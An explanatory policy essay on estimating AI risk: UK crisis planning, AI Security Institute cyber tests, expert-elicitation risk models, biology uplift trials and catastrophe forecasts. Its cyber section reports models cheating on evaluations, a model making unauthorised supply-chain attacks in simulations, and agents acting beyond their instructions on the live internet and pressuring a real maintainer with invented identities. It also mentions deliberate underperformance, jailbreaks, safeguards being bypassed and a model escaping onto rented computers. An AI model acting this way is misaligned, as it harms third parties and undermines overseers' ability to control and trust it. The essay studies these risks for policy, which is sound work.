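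Ministers have since become more worried about AI than the label "chronic" implies. In autumn 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to prepare the country for serious incidents involving autonomous AI. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected that the announcement included no timetable, new regulatory powers or obligations on developers. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the government's AI Security Institute believed, without being certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). His main proposal was an international agreement, which would not settle who in Whitehall should respond if people lost control of AI.

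### Preparing capacities instead of ranking scenarios

Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments should spend less effort ranking AI risks and more building the capacity to respond. Experts disagree too much about AI for a ranking to be reliable, and even the most likely scenario probably won't happen as described. But a government can ask what it would do if a model escaped onto rented computers today, including who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally order the computers' owners to shut them down. It can discover that these questions have no answer without knowing how likely such an escape is.

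Their method, capability-based planning, comes from defence. They began with four kinds of crisis: loss of control of AI, and AI-assisted seizures of power, biological attacks and cyber attacks. For each, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intends the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. The aim was to cover a variety of events rather than list the most likely ones. They then asked whether each government capability would help in each scenario, whether officials could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how effective it would be and what harm it might do to others.

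In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities and judged that governments would need to prepare all but one of them in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13. If this is right, partial preparation may achieve little. If a government had an independent 90% chance of getting each of 12 essential capabilities to work, it would have only a 28% chance of getting all 12 to work (0.9^12).

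The team also tried several rules for choosing what to build first. Coordination between agencies and between countries ranked near the top under most of them, which suggests that a government could start there before agreeing on the odds. But the ranking changed somewhat when the team counted only capabilities that could decisively change the outcome. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4% of scenarios, and restricting a model's deployment in 32%. A government that most wants to stop a crisis might therefore fund different capabilities from one that wants to be of some use in every crisis.

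These results are very tentative. The researchers did the rating themselves, with at most two ratings for each capability, and they present the numbers as an illustration. Their ratings are also expert judgements about events that have never happened, so the method still relies on experts, but it asks them a different kind of question. "Could the government shut down these computers within a day?" is easier to answer, and to test in an exercise, than "How likely is loss of control by 2031?"

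Governments find it harder to ignore probability when capacities are expensive. Naming a lead agency costs little and is worth doing even if a crisis is unlikely. Maintaining a large team that can trace and shut down an escaped model costs much more, and a minister must decide whether the money would save more lives in flood defence. Mengesha and colleagues accept that their method does not show how to allocate resources or when to act, and that giving every scenario equal weight is itself a choice. A similar US exercise started from fifteen planning scenarios, twelve of them about terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was also weighted towards terrorism.

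The COVID-19 pandemic supports part of their argument. A general ability to test people and trace their contacts would have been useful against many diseases, including COVID-19. But the register had correctly identified pandemics as a top risk, and without a ranking of this kind, officials would have had little reason to build that ability before many others. The UK already uses scenarios to test its capacities, so it could add a loss-of-control scenario to the next assessment, with a wide error bar on the likelihood, and find out which of the 23 areas would fail.

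## Cyberattack capability: UK tests and the step to risk estimates

The likelihood of a cyberattack depends partly on what the attackers can do, and AI models can now do some of the work for them. The UK government measures how much through the AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 and part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI's mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it studied more than 30 systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also tests models in biology and chemistry, and has found that they can help novices with difficult laboratory work, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Unlike the NRC, AISI does not issue licences, and it relies on developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI to cooperate voluntarily.

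Ministers promoted the AI Security Institute's first trends report as "evidence, not speculation" in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Hacking is a good subject for checking that description because an attempt to break into a test computer either works or fails, and software can score the result.

### How long a task can a model complete?

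One of AISI's two main measures is a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability. Length here means the time a human expert would need. The tasks require the model to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI compares the model's success rates on short and long tasks, then estimates the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives an estimate of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025.

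In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Starting from 16 minutes, two years of growth would give a horizon of about two hours at the slower rate and about nine hours at the faster rate. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. In May AISI could not yet tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

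These figures rely partly on judgement. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. If the experts overestimated every task by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long but the doubling time would be correct. An error that grows with the length of the task would distort the doubling time too. Suppose the true horizon rises from 15 minutes to two hours in two years, which is three doublings, or one every eight months. If experts mistake the two-hour tasks for four-hour ones, the same progress looks like four doublings, or one every six months. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, so it cannot rule out such an error.

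However, good evidence supports the general direction. Leaving out any one model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks.

The tests may understate the best models' abilities. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, to compare new models with old ones. Even with this limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. The longest task would take a person about 12 hours, so the suite can no longer measure the full extent of the strongest models' abilities. Without the limit, these models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

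AISI says its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. An official who extends it to 2028 is therefore making her own forecast, even though every point on the curve came from a test.

### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI's other main measure is the cyber range, a simulated network that a model must take over in many connected steps. A range called "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, as AISI noted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

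By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 runs. With so few runs, chance alone would give the newer version at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time, even if the two versions were equally good. The better evidence of improvement is that the newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a second range which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 runs according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and in 3 of 10 according to AISI's May post.

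The 20-hour figure is also a judgement. If the true figure were 10 or 40 hours, the model's score would be the same, but the skilled labour it could save an attacker would halve or double.

The range leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The network is small, the attacker already has a way in, and nobody is defending it. To use invented numbers, if a defender had a 2% chance of catching the intruder at each of the 32 steps, the intruder would escape detection about half the time (0.98^32), and a success rate of six in ten would fall to about three in ten. With a 10% chance at each step, it would fall to about one in fifty. Results from the range can't show which detection rate is more realistic. AISI is adding active defences to its tests, which should help, though it will still have to judge how closely they resemble those of a bank or a hospital.

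Some real networks are nearly as exposed as the simulated one. Attackers can also use more tokens than AISI, which allowed up to 100 million per run and found that performance would probably still improve beyond that.

Later results suggest that attackers may not have to wait long for similar abilities. In July 2026 AISI reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI also reported that month that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets around the exercise can earn a score without the skill the exercise was meant to measure, so testers now have to check how it reached the answer.

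### What a model does unasked

Cyber ranges test what a model can do when told to attack. In September 2026 AISI published a test of what a model does without such an instruction. In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra engaged in unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

One success is enough to prove a capability, but a tendency is measured by how often a behaviour occurs, which depends on the situation. OpenAI ran a different simulation and recorded 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, against 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket. Astra behaved better than the older model in OpenAI's simulation but worse in AISI's.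 Both results can be right, because the models faced different situations. An official who wants to know how Astra will behave in a hospital's computer system must judge which simulation, if either, is more like that system.

A capability test can accidentally reveal how models tend to behave. In late July 2026 AISI asked models to break into three connected simulated networks. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the models could attack and several systems that were off limits. AISI gave the models live internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests to OpenAI's model, to measure underlying ability. In 122 attempts it found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations, according to its technical paper as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned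 incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

The models may not do the same in 19 of every 122 ordinary uses. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI stressed that the versions it tested were not commercially available. AISI is also unsure how far Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, recognised that it was dealing with real people. But the incident is stronger evidence than a staged test in one respect, because AISI had not set out to provoke this behaviour.

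An AI model's tendencies also affect which attacks a risk model must count. Risk models normally count the attacks that criminals or states attempt each year. If AI models sometimes attack without instructions, the total must also include attacks that no person chose to make, and past crime figures do not help estimate those.

### From a score to a probability

To learn what a score means for a company's security, someone has to connect it to a real attack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot that tried this with Cybench, the set of 40 hacking exercises ranked by the fastest human team's time. In the pilot's scenario, a criminal group uses a targeted email to get into a large US company, installs malware, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. Experts estimated one step,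 the chance that the group successfully creates and deploys the malware once the email has worked.

Professional forecasters in another study had put that chance at 25% without AI. The experts read descriptions of five Cybench exercises of increasing difficulty. For each, they assumed it was the hardest exercise an AI model could solve and estimated the group's chance of success with that model's help. They followed a quick version of the IDEA protocol, with seven and a half minutes to answer alone, five to discuss their answers in one of two groups, and two and a half to revise them.

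Of the 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two who had misread it. These are the average final estimates of the remaining five:

| Fastest human team's time on the hardest exercise solved | Three experts in one group | Two experts in the other |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
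| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

The first column's estimates dip at the two-hour exercise partly because one expert thought it more tedious than creative. The main result is that the two groups' estimates moved far apart. On the hardest exercise, the individual estimates were 70%, 70% and 75% in one group and 38% and 38% in the other. The average of all five is 58%. Murray and colleagues summarised the results as 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve everything in Cybench.

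The experts who gave high estimates reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard problems would help them greatly. Those who gave low estimates argued that Cybench presents neat, separate puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Both arguments are reasonable, and a higher Cybench score would not settle the dispute. Some of the gap between the estimates may also come from the procedure, because each group held its own discussions and its members may have persuaded one another. Five people are too few to tell whether this happened.

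Murray and colleagues concluded that building more exercises of this kind would not help. They suggested that the greatest uncertainty may come from not knowing which measurements matter in the real world, rather than from having too few. They recommended uplift studies, which compare how much people achieve with and without the model. They also wanted more detailed scenarios, because the experts had asked how well defended the company was and how much time the criminals had, and the scenario included neither detail.

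In early 2025, a model that could solve the hardest exercises was hypothetical. AISI's results suggest that such models now exist, since Mythos Preview reliably completes tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. The bottom row of the table, where the experts disagreed most, is therefore probably the relevant one today.

### From a probability to a yearly loss

The fuller method that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 covers every parameter of an attack, from the number of attackers to the damage, including a separate probability of success for each step. Researchers first specify an attacker, a target and a type of attack. They then use past incidents and other records to estimate each parameter for an attack made without AI, and a specialist reviews the estimates. To test one reviewer, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and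 he objected to all three.

The researchers then choose about five capability levels for each parameter. They represent each level by the hardest benchmark task that a model can solve. Experts estimate the parameter at each level in the two rounds of the IDEA protocol. Superforecasters, generalists with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, lead the discussion between the rounds and question the experts' reasoning.

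The pilot's malware estimate can serve as an example of one parameter, with invented numbers for the rest. Suppose that 20 criminal groups each attack five large companies a year, which makes 100 attempts. The email gets the attackers in 10% of the time. If the malware then works, they have a 40% chance of getting what they want, and each successful attack does $20 million of damage. Without AI, the expected number of successes is 100 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 1 a year. If AI changes only the malware step, the results are:

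| Chance that the malware step succeeds | Expected successes a year | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (no AI) | 1.0 | $20 million |
| 38% (lower group) | 1.5 | $30 million |
| 58% (average of all five experts) | 2.3 | $47 million |
| 72% (higher group) | 2.9 | $57 million |

As in NUREG-1150, a computer repeats the calculation many times instead of relying on the average. Each time, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from within that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. In the example, about 60% of the draws would come from the higher group of experts and 40% from the lower group, so the results would cluster around $57 million and $30 million. This matters if a regulator has set a limit of $50 million a year, because the average is below the limit but three of the five experts think the model exceeds it.

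The simulation also accounts for lopsided ranges. For quantities such as attempts, Murray and colleagues use a curve whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If attempts range from 50 to 400 and the most likely number is 100, the mean is (50 + 400 + 400) ÷ 6, or about 142. Using the most likely number instead of the mean would understate the expected damage by nearly a third.

### Weak points and replies

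Suitable experts are scarce. When Murray and colleagues applied the method, they approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, in a process that takes weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked an AI model to play five invented experts, and one human specialist checked the answers.

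In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human ones by less than 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and help would be most useful there. In two of the other scenarios, the simulated answers implied that attackers would do less damage with current AI than without it. Murray and colleagues think this was partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data justified. They present the technique as experimental and say that publishing exact figures at least lets critics identify the ones they dispute, which is a good reason to publish but does not make the figures reliable.

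Treating connected steps as independent can also distort the result. Suppose half of all criminal groups are skilled, and skilled groups always succeed at two steps while the others always fail at both. Each step has a 50% chance of success, so multiplying the two chances gives 25%, but the true chance of passing both is 50%. Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the one before, which in this case is 100%. This works if the experts remember to picture an attacker skilled enough to have passed the earlier steps.

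The method only partly captures the link between success and the number of attackers. Experts can raise their estimate of the number of attackers for a more capable model, but the simulation does not add attackers in runs where success happens to be more likely. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave it to future work. They are more worried that testers might fail to bring out a model's full ability, or that the model might deliberately underperform, because either would make every estimate too low. Rasmussen's team handled this kind of common-cause failure badly in its reactor study.

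Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Once every new model solves all the tasks, the score and the estimated risk stop rising, even if the models continue to improve. Murray and colleagues therefore chose benchmarks on which scores could still rise. In October 2025 the best models they considered solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. The researchers expect to replace benchmarks over time and to add uplift studies and incident reports. But each new benchmark requires a new round of expert estimates, and AISI's suite went from showing a useful trend to reaching its upper limit within a few months.

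Other simplifications bias the estimates in opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not respond with better tools of their own, which probably overstates the risk. They also give too little weight to rare, enormous losses, which understates it.

The strongest reply to these objections would be a record of correct predictions. One scenario predicts that once AI models can solve all of BountyBench, ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise substantially, enough for security companies to notice. Murray and colleagues also want to publish predictions before uplift studies begin and compare them with the results. Until they have done this, they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, though they think their models can help rank risks. The NRC took much the same position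 on reactor estimates in 1979.

### What governments use

Murray and colleagues name no government that has adopted their method. Two AISI employees and one from the US cybersecurity agency took part in the 2025 pilot, but as individuals. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages risk modelling, and the researchers designed their method to cover the dangers the code lists, but this falls short of official use.

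AISI publishes measurements of what models can do and how that is changing, rather than estimates of damage. It says its results do not show how well models would perform against defended, real-world systems. It shares its findings with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on how to protect themselves.

A capability score may be enough to support the centre's advice to fix known weaknesses. Fixing them is worthwhile for most companies whether AI adds 5% or 50% to the number of successful attacks, so the centre can give this advice without settling the experts' dispute. Restricting a model is much more expensive, and its benefit depends on how many attacks it would prevent and what they would cost, neither of which AISI's tests measure.

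## Biological weapons: expert forecasts and a controlled trial

Murray and colleagues wanted uplift studies of hacking because a benchmark score could not show how much a model helps a real attacker. In biology, researchers have measured uplift in a physical laboratory. The concern is that AI models could guide people with little training through work that used to take years to learn, including making a dangerous virus. Specialists have also made forecasts of how better models would change the risk of an epidemic, which suggest more danger than the laboratory results do.

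### The forecasts

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the specialists had doctorates, and 59% claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again, assuming AI had reached each of thirteen capabilities.

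One of these was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark on troubleshooting laboratory experiments. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. Even specialists scored only 21.1% on the questions without images.

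The institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives these medians for the specialists:

| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

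The superforecasters gave similar answers. The last row combines two measures. Developers would protect their models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse, and governments would require sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. Half of all non-experts being able to make influenza virus seems much more dangerous than a model doing well on a test, yet the median for it is slightly lower. Perhaps the specialists took the test score as a sign of rapid AI progress in general. The medians are too rough, though, for an official to read much into small differences between them.

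Most participants expected models to match the virologists only after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them. According to METR (2026), o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties. An official who took the forecasts literally would then have raised her estimate of the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5%.

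### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps a beginner in practice. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety filters. All participants had four hours of training in how to use AI before they were assigned to a group. They then worked alone, with minimal instructions, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

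The tasks represented stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus that cannot reproduce by itself and is generally simpler to make than influenza, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
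|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row represents five people out of 76 and four out of 77. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted everyone. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

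Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in one statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. It suggests that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% chance that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.3. These figures deserve less weight than the main result because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results.

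### Why the result does not rule out a real effect

The trial found no benefit on its main measure, but so few people succeeded that it could easily have missed one. If AI raised a novice's chance of completing the core tasks by a factor of 1.3, from 6.6% to 8.7%, then on average five people in the internet group and between six and seven in the AI group would succeed. But luck would typically move each number by two or three, so the AI group would have fewer successes than the internet group about one time in four.

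The difference would also have had to be large to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, a rate of 17%. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (from a rate of 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, which 150 people would have been enough to tell apart. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 8.7%, they would have needed roughly 2,000 people in each group.

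However, the trial is good evidence against a very large effect. If AI had made novices five times as likely to succeed, about 25 people in the AI group would have completed the core tasks instead of four.

An earlier risk model shows why effects between these extremes matter. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a rise of ten percentage points in the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. Combined with significant results in a study of attack planning, this rise might increase the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6%. At the top of the trial's range, AI would raise the success rate by just over ten points, from 6.6% to about 17%, for a virus that is easier to make. The trial therefore makes such a rise unlikely for mid-2025 models but does not exclude it.

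The trial may have understated what AI could do for a determined attacker. Participants had only eight weeks, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. However, the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain unnoticed. They also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how many novices could complete a real project, with or without AI.

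### How the experts did on the trial

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, while the superforecasters' medians were 8% and 16%. The groups of forecasters were small, so this is weak evidence that superforecasters are better at such questions. It does suggest that people who know a laboratory technique well are poor at predicting how quickly a beginner will learn it.

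In the two studies, experts underestimated how soon models would match virologists on a test and overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory. Someone who corrected only the first mistake would have become more worried than the evidence justified.

The later survey also gives a reason not to treat 1.5% as the current risk. Its participants' median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, although o3 had by then matched the virologists. Their definition was slightly broader because it included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group, the median rose to 0.7%. It makes little sense for a test score to imply a higher risk than a fivefold improvement shown in the laboratory. The two surveys had different participants,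 which may explain part of the gap, but the later group had considered a result much closer to the harm.

After learning the real results, 65 participants answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This seems a reasonable response to one inconclusive trial. Skill is also only one factor in the risk model, and the trial gave no new evidence about how many people want to cause an epidemic.

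### What the UK government found

AISI asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a virology experiment. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol as those who used only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so an odds ratio of 4.7 does not mean that the AI group was 4.7 times as likely to succeed. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would mean that 54% of the AI group had, which is 2.7 times the rate.

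The main difference from the trial is that AISI assessed a document, while Hong and colleagues assessed what people physically made. AISI checked selected protocols in a real laboratory to validate its scoring, but someone who has never done the work can still fail to carry out a feasible protocol. Written tasks also produce more successes, which makes an effect easier to detect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks. The review concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital work than for physical work.

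AISI has also run laboratory studies, and reports that novices with access to AI can succeed at hard tasks and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Its trends report includes neither success rates nor results for people without AI, so it is unclear how much AI helped. Heavier users may have succeeded more often because they were more motivated. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people who used AI more did not do significantly better at growing cells.

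Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of the models released in 2026. The participants in the later survey expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks if researchers repeated the trial that year, and 11% in 2030. They underestimated the pace of progress on the virology test, so these forecasts could also be too low.

The largest recent study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), describes work at Amazon in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for hypothetical attacks with or without a pre-release model. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The researchers had decided beforehand that uplift would count as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for people starting from scratch and for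 people revising an existing plan. They found no material uplift in biology but did find it for radiological weapons. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are themselves expert judgements about what would have worked.

### Safeguards before proof

In response to their measurements, Amazon's developers trained the model further and updated its filters to deal with radiological requests. The model then fell below the threshold in a repeat of the test. If the developers had relied on this result alone, they would have had no reason to add safeguards in biology.

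Other developers acted before they had such a result. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although it had not established that the model had reached the threshold requiring them. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution over biology with its ChatGPT agent. Both companies had tested their models and could not confidently rule out that they would give a novice serious help. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could use Opus 4 without its safety filters, so the trial partly tested the kind of help those safeguards were meant to prevent.

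The UK government has mostly measured capabilities and tested safeguards. AISI attacks developers' safeguards to find weak points. In one test of biological misuse, its experts got past a model's defences in ten minutes, but they needed more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

The main argument for acting early is that proof takes too long. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, notes that a team of four worked on the trial for over a year and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Filters also take months to build. A developer that waits for a trial to find a danger will have no tested safeguard ready, and people will already be using the model. Starting early also gives developers time to make their filters block fewer harmless questions. The specialists' forecasts imply that reducing the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4% would save at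 least 850 lives a year in expectation (0.85% of 100,000).

That last figure should be discounted heavily. It assumes that AI has enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, whereas about 5% of the trial's AI group completed the core tasks with an easier virus. It also includes the benefit of screening DNA orders, which a developer's filters cannot provide.

One argument against strict filters is that the evidence for them is weak. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* described the research as nascent and often speculative, and the trial later gave some support to people who doubted that benchmark scores meant much in a laboratory. Filters also block some legitimate questions from scientists, which will hinder them more as models become more useful for research. The protection is also incomplete, since by December 2025 AISI had found a way past the safeguards of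 every system it had tested. People who download an open-weight model can cheaply remove its refusals, so strict filters on one company's model may lead an attacker to use another.

The case for precaution seems stronger for models that a developer keeps on its own computers. The developer can relax a filter if later evidence is reassuring, and seven hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for the novices who are the main concern. But no trial of 153 people can rule out a small effect, so "we cannot rule it out" could justify almost any restriction indefinitely. Developers should say in advance what results would lead them to loosen or tighten a safeguard.

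Open-weight models are harder to safeguard because a developer cannot add a filter to copies people have already downloaded. The METR post says its proposal, a laboratory trial about twice a year with benchmark tests in between, would not work for irreversible releases. A decision to publish such a model has to rest on a forecast of what people will be able to do with it later, including with tools that do not yet exist. Screening DNA orders would still provide some protection, because it applies whichever model an attacker has used.

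## Expert probabilities of AI catastrophe and the dispute over using them

Researchers could check some of the biology forecasts against a laboratory trial, but no trial can show whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity. Governments that want a probability for the worst outcomes have to take it from surveys and forecasting tournaments, where estimates range from below 0.1% to more than 20%. Much of this spread arises because studies define "catastrophe" differently. It means hundreds of millions of deaths in one study and can mean a financial loss in another.

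### The main estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, and most of the others were experts on particular dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts, explained their reasons and could earn money by persuading others. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

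The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Among the experts themselves, a quarter gave 0.25% or less and a quarter gave 12% or more, according to Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion changed few participants' minds. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the others were. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought because events would not soon prove them wrong.

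The institute now also surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. Respondents answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

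| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An official who wants one number from this table must also judge how likely each scenario is. If she gives rapid progress a 25% chance and treats all other scenarios as slow progress, her estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%.

The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of this by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups thought that if it happens at all, there is a one-in-four chance it will happen by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives a chance of roughly 15% that it will happen by 2031.

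The third set of numbers comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts in 37 countries. The experts answered questions about 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy or privacy.

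On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Weapons and cyberattacks came next, at 21.0%.

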